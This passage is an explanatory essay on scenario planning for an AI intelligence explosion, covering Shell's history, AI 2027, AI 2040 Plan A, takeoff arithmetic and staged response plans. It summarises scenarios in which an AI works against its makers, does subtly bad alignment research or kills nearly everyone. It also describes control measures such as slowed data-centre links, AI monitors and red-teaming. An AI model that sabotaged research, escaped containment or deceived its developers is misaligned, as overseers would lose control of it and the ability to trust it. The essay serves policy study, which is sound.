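# Scenario planning for an intelligence explosion

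## What an intelligence explosion is and how scenario planning works

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so that each generation helps build the next one faster. Scenario planning means writing detailed stories about how the future could unfold and using them to prepare decisions. Several research groups now write scenarios, with specific dates, about how governments could respond once AI begins to automate AI research, and then look for the points where those responses would fail.

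### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) restates it: once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems, progress might accelerate and capabilities climb rapidly. The loop starts when a company trains a model that is good at programming and running experiments, and sets it to work on the company's own research. The research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is a better researcher, and the company sets it to work too. Human researchers direct everything at first, but their share of the work shrinks with each round until AI systems do most of it. If the process goes on long enough, it ends in superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

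In the classic version of the loop, AI speeds up software research rather than hardware production, because a better training method works on chips the company already owns, while a new data centre takes years to build. The usual measure of the loop's speed is the R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help than without it. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiplier of 1.5, at which a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help, including time spent waiting for experiments.

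Faster research does not guarantee an explosion, since discoveries also get harder to make. Research speed has to grow faster than the work each new step requires. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months, each new generation doubles the speed of research, and each further step needs one and a half times as much work as the last. The next generation then takes nine months and the one after it less than seven, and in theory an endless series of generations would fit within four years. If each step instead needs two and a half times as much work, the gaps grow to fifteen months and then almost nineteen, and there is no explosion. Nobody has settled which case is closer to reality. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios, told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI already writes huge amounts of the code at OpenAI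 and Anthropic, but that nobody knows how much faster full automation would make the research.

Physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but perhaps not soon enough to help a government. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that ordinary research would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years; with a research speed multiplier of 100, AI systems would reach the same point in 18 to 37 days. That multiplier is only illustrative, but even a multiplier of 10 would reduce five years of research to six months. Governments often take longer than that to pass one contested law, and much longer to negotiate an arms treaty and set up inspections.

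Officials might also find out late. In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps its best model for internal research, and only a few dozen US officials know what it can do. The president hears options from business as usual to nationalisation, postpones the choice, and adds some security requirements to a defence contract. Chinese spies steal the model anyway. The episode is fictional, but it fairly depicts how a government behaves without a prepared response, which is why these groups want one written in advance.

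### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is an internally consistent story, with specific dates, of how events could unfold. It is not necessarily the most likely one. Most of the rigor comes from keeping the story consistent. For example, if two governments sign a treaty in March, someone in the story must have negotiated it over the winter and had a reason to do so.

A forecast, by contrast, is a statement of what will happen, and it usually extends a present trend. Pierre Wack, who had run scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. The world mostly stays as it is, so people come to trust the projections, which then fail just when something large changes. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow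 by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Wack proposed separating what is already settled about the future from what is still open. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict that the river will flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad a few days after that. How people downstream will respond is still open, and a set of scenarios should differ on questions like this.

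Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, describe scenario work as "possibilistic" thinking. Planners consider how bad or good an outcome would be and under what conditions it could arise, without estimating odds that nobody can calculate. Any detailed story is improbable, and each added detail makes it more so. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the ones before, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time. Yet Montgomery and Nelson warn that the more events a scenario contains, the more likely it will seem to readers.

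A plan is a set of decisions that somebody intends to make. A scenario describes circumstances in which the plan might be carried out, including other people's plans.

Scenario writers have had at least three different purposes, and readers who confuse them will criticise a scenario for failing to do something its writers never attempted. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) find all three in the early history of the method. American practitioners came to focus on how likely an outcome was, French practitioners on what ought to happen, and Shell's planners on what was plausible. Scenarios about AI can be divided the same way.

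A predictive scenario gives its authors' best guess, at each point, of what happens next, so it can be checked against events. Exploratory scenarios come in sets that cover several possible futures without ranking them. A set can fairly be criticized for leaving out a future that mattered or for not changing anyone's decisions. The size of the set also matters. Shell's team began with six or seven scenarios and cut them to three, but noticed that managers then picked the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the team usually wrote two. In a prescriptive scenario, one actor follows a recommended plan and everyone else reacts as their incentives suggest. The relevant objection is that the plan would not produce the good results even if it were followed, rather than that the government behaves unusually well, since that behavior is what the scenario recommends.

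### From RAND to Shell

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that the first users of scenario planning, in the 1950s, were the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. The best-known figure at RAND was Herman Kahn, a strategist who described how a nuclear war might start, unfold and end. According to Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Kahn left RAND in 1961 for the Hudson Institute, which sold such methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, and Wack met Kahn in California in 1965.

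Shell at that time planned six years ahead with a computer-driven system that assumed existing trends would continue. Wack first tried an alternative for Shell's French company, combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market, to get four futures. A set of four global scenarios followed in 1971. Senior managers found them reasonable but did not know how to use them.

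The team then studied the actors one at a time. For each oil-exporting country, it asked how much oil was in the ground and how much money the government could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and many useful ways to spend the income. The states with the largest reserves therefore had good reason to pump less and charge more, whatever the oil companies assumed, and Wack's team concluded that a break in supply was coming. In September 1972 it gave Shell's top management one group of scenarios built around that break and another in which it never came. One scenario in the second group required what the team called three miracles: huge finds in every oil province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for paper money, and no war or accident to disrupt a system without spare capacity. The team included it to show managers how many unlikely things they had to assume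 to continue as before.

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell's scenarios have been famous ever since. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote in the business magazine strategy+business that scenario planning had alerted Shell's directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union.

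The record for 1973 is more modest, even according to people who were there. Wack wrote that the 1972 scenarios placed the break in 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation, and that only about a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the warning before the embargo. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974. His *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) reports that the highest scenario in the book of January 1973 had oil reaching $6.15 a barrel, against his own earlier guess of $10 to $12. Jefferson also says the scenario work encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, which the company later gave up as unprofitable.

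Historians disagree about how much the scenarios helped Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls a direct link between the scenarios and better strategy or financial success "questionable" and traces much of the legend to business publishing in the late 1980s and 1990s, when Kleiner and the editor Harriet Rubin made Wack into a corporate visionary. Two articles that Shell insiders published on the scenarios in 1979 and 1980 do not mention Wack. Turnbull accepts much of this account but uses Wack's papers to argue that the scenarios did influence Shell, and British government archives to argue that they also reached ministers. Turnbull also notes that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages at the time, which makes Shell's foresight look less unusual.

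Shell's planners understood why a crisis was coming but were badly wrong about its date and size. Evidence that this understanding made Shell money is thin, and much of it comes from former staff and writers who worked with them. Understanding the cause was useful to an oil company even when the date was wrong by two years. A government preparing for an intelligence explosion has less room for error on timing, which is one reason the groups now writing AI scenarios argue so much about it.

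### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. It is a predictive scenario that follows a single timeline month by month, centered on a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called that pace roughly their median guess and thought events could plausibly move up to about five times faster or slower. Late in 2027 the story reaches a branch point, where a decision splits it into different continuations. Evidence has leaked that the company's newest AI is working against its makers, and a small committee of company leaders and government officials must choose whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, they keep using it because they fear losing to China, and AI systems eventually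 kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut it down and build safer systems, and the committee ends up controlling superintelligence. The group has since summarized the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a prescriptive scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world holds off superintelligence until 2040. It is the most detailed plan of its kind, and it is contested. Larsen led the work, with Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo again among the authors and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joining them. With it, the same group moved from forecasting to recommending. *Plan A* recommends adopting the plan and predicts what would follow, so a critic can reject the prediction without disputing that a deal is desirable. It takes the form of a story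 because the group believes most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of them succeeding, a test it calls scenario scrutiny. *Plan A* is compared with four alternatives, labelled B, C, D and S, which represent the other main ways the United States could respond.

### The parts of a response plan

Response plans differ widely in what they recommend, but the detailed ones share five parts. The baseline timeline gives the dates at which AI milestones would arrive if no government intervened, and so determines how much time there is to respond. Stages are the steps of the response, each with a stage condition that must be met before the next stage begins. Premises are what must be true for the stages to work, such as that each party to a deal can check whether the others are keeping it. Fallbacks are instructions for what to do if a premise fails.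 Tests are attempts to find flaws in the plan before it is needed, whether by arguing against it, rerunning it on a faster or slower timeline, or having people play presidents and company heads to see what they choose.

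## Setting the baseline timeline

Nobody knows when AI could automate AI research, so a plan for governments has to assume a date. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. That range is too wide for a single scenario, because a president with one year could do little beyond issuing emergency orders, while one with ten could negotiate a treaty. Planners therefore pick a few milestones, date the first, and work out how quickly the others would follow if no government stepped in.

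### The path without intervention

*AI 2040* uses Plan D as its baseline. In this scenario, the leading companies race through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed and spend a small share of their resources, at least 1%, on safety. All five authors who gave odds consider it the most likely path, with estimates between 25% and 50%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, lists Plan D's dates and R&D multipliers, which compare the speed of AI software research with today's.

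The first milestone is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human AI researcher faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at AI research. The last column below shows a year divided by each multiplier.

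| Milestone | Date in Plan D | R&D multiplier | Time needed for a year of research at today's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Early 2030 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2030 | 25 | 15 days |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Late 2030 | 250 | 35 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Late 2030 | 2,000 | About 4 hours |
| Superintelligence | Early 2031 | 10,000 | 53 minutes |

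Takeoff lasts about a year on this path, but most of the research happens near the end. Suppose a company spends five months at a multiplier of 5, four months at 25 and three months at 250, leaving out the higher multipliers. It would complete about two years' worth of research in the first period, eight in the second and more than sixty in the third. Officials who spent the first nine months deciding what to do would have seen ten years of progress and would face six times as much in the next three months.

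The group's announcement of *AI 2040* gives 2030 as the year superintelligence would have arrived, but the table gives early 2031. The difference of a few months hardly matters because the forecast is uncertain by years.

### Deriving the length of takeoff

The multipliers also determine how long takeoff lasts. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates how many years humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that number by the multiplier.

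The forecasters guessed, for example, that humans would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At a multiplier of 25, that work would take nine months. But the multiplier keeps rising, reaching 250 by the end. If it rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of work, the whole 19 years' worth takes about three and a half months. The forecast's median dates for the two milestones, July and November 2027, are four months apart.

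The 19 years are a guess about something nobody has seen. The forecasters' 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years, and at 380 the same arithmetic gives six years instead of three and a half months. For the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, the median is 95 years of human work and the range is 2.4 to a million years. Their range for the arrival of superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The story, in which it arrives in December 2027, does not convey this uncertainty.

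The estimated length of a takeoff depends on its starting point. In an earlier framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated how much more computing power and algorithmic progress it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's median estimate for this transition was about three years. Much of that time comes before research is fully automated, so the estimate is compatible with a one-year takeoff that starts later.

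In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added training time to its model. This slows the predicted takeoff, because a better algorithm has no effect until someone trains an AI with it. Lifland and Halstead also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland shortens takeoff because AI would speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. For the same reason, Halstead caps takeoff at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulated runs. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case some unmodelled step of research can't be sped up.

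### Why the default year is 2030

*AI 2027* had companies automating AI research in 2027, and *AI 2040* has them on course to do it in 2030. The later date comes mostly from the group's use of a different person's estimate, so it is less of a retreat than it looks. According to Hamamoto, when the first project began, Kokotajlo put roughly even odds on things going at least as fast as the 2027 timeline. The equivalent year for Larsen was 2030 when work on *Plan A* began. The group wanted its scenarios to span its uncertainty about timelines, and a second story set in 2027 would not have shown readers a slower world.

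The authors have never agreed on when artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across the board, will arrive. When they finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland described the scenario's timing as roughly their mode, the single most likely date. Their forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which can put the median well after the mode.

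Kokotajlo now expects AI to progress somewhat faster than *AI 2040* depicts. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. On those numbers, the automated coder will probably arrive earlier than in the baseline, but there is a 20% chance that nobody will have built one by January 2035.

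Until August 2026, it was also unclear whether the group's forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. Its supplements implied that they did, but some of its members were assuming no such slowdowns. All of its forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A response plan needs this kind of baseline because, if the baseline already included delays from government action, planners would count those delays again when estimating the plan's effects.

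### What the models contributed

*AI 2027* came with detailed numerical forecasts, but only parts of the story were built from them, as Lifland explained in an interview about the scenario, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team did most of the compute forecast early and copied its numbers into the story. To decide what the fictional AI would want, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the most likely one, though Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance.

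The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have required extensive rewriting, so the team changed little. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise, Lifland said, the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The date came from Kokotajlo's intuition that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it for those. A flaw in the model therefore does not refute the date, but the model also supports the date less than its equations suggest.

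Lifland also described a problem with writing a baseline by choosing the most likely event at each point. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, then in any given month it probably won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is slightly better than even. A story that always takes the most likely next step will therefore be too calm, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably was.

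### The dispute over the timeline model

Critics of the *AI 2027* timeline model have focused on the shape of its curve for the length of coding tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled person would need for the task. That length has been doubling every few months, and the model gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would come sooner than the last.

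Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 45 months. If the doubling time stays constant, 45 months allow only ten doublings, which make the tasks about a thousand times as long. On the accelerating curve, task length becomes infinite on the same date whether AI starts from one-minute or one-hour tasks, so today's measured ability hardly affects that date. The argument for acceleration is that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length has no finite limit, so the curve must bend upward somewhere. That may well be right, but forecasters can't use it to work out when the bend will come.

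Small differences in the inputs also affect the timeline. Lifland's median for the present doubling time is 4.5 months and Kokotajlo's is 4. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project listed this among the most important reasons their dates differ.

The AI Futures Project has conceded much of the criticism. In August 2026 it wrote that its task-length method has "huge weaknesses", because people disagree strongly about the curve and nobody knows what task length would amount to an automated coder. Lifland had distrusted the *AI 2027* model from the start. The model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, for December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which he now thinks was closer to right. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long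 as the other forecasters did. The group replaced the model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The August 2026 update added a method that does not depend on task length. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that engineers at the leading companies now work twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He assumes this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

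That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put it at 4. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions unchanged, the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030 if the uplift starts at 1.04, and in the autumn of 2027 if it starts at 4. So even the lowest measurement gives a date close to the baseline in *AI 2040*, provided the gain keeps doubling every five months.

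A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence. It is only a small reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards views they already held. A reader who commented on the update raised the more basic objection that even a large speed-up of human programmers is no evidence that AI can work without them. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Few people in the field would dispute that, but the date depends on how long AI takes to master the last few.

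### Correcting a baseline as events arrive

A scenario with dates in it can be checked as the dates pass. Kokotajlo first tried this in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, notes that it follows one detailed timeline, unlike most scenario sets, and that it offered early cues on matters such as the availability of computing power. Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland list among the things it got right the rise of chatbots, sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These hits are impressive for something written more than a year before ChatGPT, but Kokotajlo and Lifland picked them out afterwards, and a list of hits doesn't show how many predictions failed.

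The group checked *AI 2027* more systematically by comparing its numerical predictions with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found early that year that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group had raised its estimate to 70% to 90%. Some of the increase came from grading changes. The group had dropped some older predictions and now scored companies' internal research speed-up separately from the public's.

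*AI 2027* starts in April 2025 and reaches the automated coder 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 28 months, so the automated coder arrives in the summer of 2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

The events in the story were less accurate than its numerical predictions. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has consolidated the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign that this has happened. It also doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security it predicted, which would protect them against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The story was closer on the best Chinese models, which it placed about six months behind the American ones, when the real gap was about seven months.

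A more serious limitation of adjusting for pace is that it assumes progress will keep lagging the scenario by the same proportion, but all the evidence so far comes from before AI did most of the research. The rapid acceleration in *AI 2027* depends on the feedback loop, and progress at 75% of the scenario's pace in 2026 is weak evidence of how strong that loop will be.

Forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits predictions made in mid-January for the whole year. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative.

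### Evidence from 2026

Kokotajlo told the senators that AI now writes almost all of the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if that is true, research as a whole may not go much faster. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. AI would have to do four-fifths of the work instantly to reach the multiplier of 5 that Plan D assigns to the automated coder.

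Estimates of the actual speed-up differ widely. Greenblatt's private estimate is that AI makes labour in AI research as a whole 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's surveys suggest rapid growth. Staff put coding uplift at 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 and at 4 times with one from April 2026, so the gain over unaided work doubled more than three times in seven months. The AI Futures Project suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate the help they get, but points out that this bias would create a trend only if it were growing. The two surveys are also not quite comparable, because the first covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and gave a median, while the second gave a geometric mean.

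Research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, which the forecasters call research taste. P-Zero Research is developing a test of research taste, and in its preliminary results the AI model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland responded by assuming that AI's research taste will improve somewhat faster. Halstead took the results as a sign that the automated coder may come sooner, but also thinks that coding uplift could slow if AI's alignment and the soundness of its beliefs lag behind its technical skill.

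METR's measurements of task length have become less useful because the best models now do so well on its tasks. In 80,000 Hours' *#253*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo argued that task length appears to be growing faster than exponentially, as *AI 2027* predicted, but this is hard to tell from the measurements.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their importance. Its report, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), found that both groups of outside forecasters had also raised their expectations over the previous nine months. Planners can't infer from these forecasts when the automated coder will arrive, because AI could transform the economy by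 2040 whether companies automate their research in 2028 or in 2035.

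## Writing the response in stages

Planners can use a baseline to estimate how much time they have, but they also have to decide where the response should end up. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its listed authors, complains that most proposals amount to regulating a little more, a little less, or reacting to things as they come up. He argues that governments can't do any of these well without knowing what they are aiming for. Planners therefore begin a staged plan by defining its last stage.

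### Working back from the end

Plan A ends with people handing some control to AI and then building superintelligence. The earlier stages come from working backward from that ending. Before anyone hands over control, researchers must know how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy, and they don't yet. Finding out will take years and an enormous amount of research, so the plan relies on AI systems as good as top human experts to do much of it. To reach that level without racing, countries must be able to see one another's research and agree on its pace. For that, each must know roughly where the others' chips are. Washington and Beijing won't let each other look without a deal, so the story starts with one.

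Every stage needs a purpose, someone to carry it out, a rough duration and a condition for moving to the next stage. The condition is the hardest part to write. A date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not the work is done. A vague condition such as "AI is safe" leaves officials arguing about whether they have met it, probably while companies press them to move on. A usable condition specifies what evidence is needed, who judges it and what happens if it is unclear.

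*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project to build human-level AI, uses formal checkpoints to handle unclear evidence. At each one, developers must present a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe to go on to the next stage. If they can't, they stay at the current stage, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. Either the leadership or technical staff can call an emergency pause.

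Once the stages are in order, planners write the story forward year by year, which reveals timing problems. For example, Alexander estimates that preparing the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years. If engineers began work only when the two countries signed a deal, research might not restart within a year. Either someone has to start building the equipment before the deal, or the first year has to rely on cruder checks, as it deliberately does in Plan A.

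### A wise United States and an ordinary world

Plan A is a prescriptive scenario, so it stipulates that the United States chooses well. Everyone else follows their incentives. Alexander says this includes trying to thwart America when that would benefit them. The plan's success in the story doesn't make a wise president likely, and as of October 2026 the authors gave Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

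The rule makes China's consent the hardest event in the story to justify, because it can't simply be declared. The rule also means the plan can't depend on trust. A Chinese government that would cheat if it could must still see keeping the deal as the better choice.

### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

The AI Futures Project keeps revising the scenario. In July 2026 Alexander described a yearly payment to citizens, funded by the AI economy, that began at $25,000 in 2033 and reached $1.6 million in 2035. When Hamamoto reread the text on 4 October, the payment began at $45,000 in 2032 and reached about $1 million in 2035. The stages came in the same order in both accounts.

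| Stage, as of October 2026 | Who acts | Purpose | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029: deal and training pause | The US and China, then most other countries | Stop the race and find the chips | Each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power |
| 2030: restart | The Consortium, the group of countries in the deal | Agree on rules for research | Countries can watch one another's AI research |
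| 2030 to 2035: scaling | Companies, under national regulators | Build AI that can help solve the safety problem | AI matches top human experts in every field |
| 2035 to 2040: capability pause | Human and AI researchers | Learn how to make AI trustworthy | Regulators have strong evidence that the best AI systems can be trusted |
| From 2040: cautious resumption | Regulators and trusted AI systems | Build superintelligence | None; this is the end state |

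#### The deal and the pause

In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but it changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. A series of alarming episodes convinces the government that it has lost control of events, while its analysts warn that slowing AI development alone would give China a dangerous advantage. In 2029 the president proposes that the two countries slow down together, and China accepts.

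China's leaders in the story have been worrying about job loss, unrest and AI that escapes human control. They also fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first, and they would prefer an enforced tie to losing. That motive depends on China being behind. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will be behind, or that Beijing would see itself that way. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more.

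The deal begins with a pause on all new training runs, though companies can keep running the models they already have. Without this pause, either country could finish a dangerous model while inspectors were still counting chips, and on the baseline timeline the automated coder is due in early 2030. During the pause, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, both governments have enough evidence to act on. Missing chips or late monitoring equipment could delay the restart. That would be expensive for companies, but neither country would gain a lead because the pause would still be in force.

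#### The restart and its four principles

In 2030 the Consortium lets research resume under four principles. One, "Buy time", means slowing down whenever high confidence in safety requires it. Another, "Total research transparency", means that companies publish almost all their AI research, while customers' use of AI stays private. Rival companies and outside auditors can then see how each leading model was trained and raise the alarm, which makes it very hard to train secret loyalties into a model.

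The third principle is to spread AI broadly. This follows largely from the first two, since other companies can catch up once the leaders publish their methods and stop racing ahead. Dozens of companies in many countries then reach the frontier.

The fourth principle, reversibility, means being able to undo progress if something goes wrong. The Consortium steers companies towards improving AI with more chips rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

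Reversibility is the hardest of the four to maintain, because the plan lets computing power grow so much. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down. Under the plan, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

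Transparency adds to the danger because companies must publish new algorithms even if the Consortium then forbids anyone to use them. A country that left the deal would have a stock of forbidden techniques ready to try. If the deal broke down and the new data centres survived, the world could be worse off than if it had never made the deal, so the plan has to include a way to disable or destroy them. In a one-page summary added in September 2026, the group restates reversibility as keeping self-destruct switches on data centres.

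#### Scaling to the level of top experts

From 2030 to 2035, companies train steadily better AI under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In Plan A, AI takes about five years to go from the automated coder to the level of top experts, compared with less than a year in the baseline. The economy still changes faster than any country has experienced. As of October 2026, the scenario had real GDP growing by about 50% in 2032, and AI and robots doing about 85% of all labour, weighted by economic value, by 2035. That growth gives governments and voters a reason to stay in the deal.

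Each step up is supposed to rest on a safety case, but countries will disagree about the evidence. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company finds early signs in 2031 that an AI could keep learning after release, from fairly small amounts of data. The technique would be worth a lot of money, but it would also help any hidden project and undermine the safety cases, which depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators want to allow it, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too.

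The scenario generalises from this case to a rule that a training practice is banned everywhere when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure. Agreements normally narrow the room for bargaining, but here two rivals would make their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle a dispute. The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better idea, and considered even this loose arrangement a large improvement on the present.

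It probably is an improvement, since today neither government would learn of the breakthrough in time. But the example is easy, because the rule that America chooses well excludes the harder case, in which an American company makes the discovery and the US government doesn't want to give it up. The Consortium's good decisions are also presented as effects of the plan. That makes them predictions, and the scenario gives little reason to expect a contest of bargaining power to produce them. Alexander's explanation is that trustworthy AI forecasters will by then be advising voters and politicians. That may help by 2035, but in 2031 such advisers would barely exist.

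#### The pause at expert level

In 2035, once AI matches or surpasses top experts in every field, the Consortium stops making it more capable. It stops at this level because such AI would be good enough to do research but, hopefully, not good enough to escape. The research is on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. The difficulty is that people would be relying on the AI's advice about how they can trust it when they don't yet trust it.

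The safety case at this stage therefore assumes that the AI may be hostile. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything each model does and report anything suspicious to people. Teams of attackers keep testing the defences. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models under strict containment to find out what they would try. These measures might contain an AI as clever as the best humans, but nobody expects them to contain a superintelligence.

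Even if a hostile AI couldn't escape, it could still do subtly bad alignment research, so the first task is to get the AI systems to do the research in good faith. In the scenario, safety cases based on containment begin to reach their limits during the pause, alignment becomes a mature science in 2038, and people begin to trust AI in 2039.

Alexander speaks of spending about ten years on alignment and other problems with AI at this level, but the scenario allows only five. If the research took the full ten, the pause would end in 2045, and the countries would have to maintain the deal for 16 years.

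#### Resuming in 2040

By 2040 the best AI systems have goals that anyone can inspect, and power over them is spread more evenly than it was in 2026. Regulators gradually loosen the rules. In Alexander's account, AI takes over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, including the final say over nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. If ordered to launch the missiles for no reason, an AI in charge of them would refuse.

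At this stage, people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut everything down. After a mistake in 2040, they might not have time to stop and start again, as they would have in 2035, so this stage needs the strictest condition.

Building superintelligence requires even more evidence, because a method that works for expert-level AI may fail for something much smarter. In the scenario, the next intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story. He would give the trusted AI systems until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

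### Why the plan neither races nor stops

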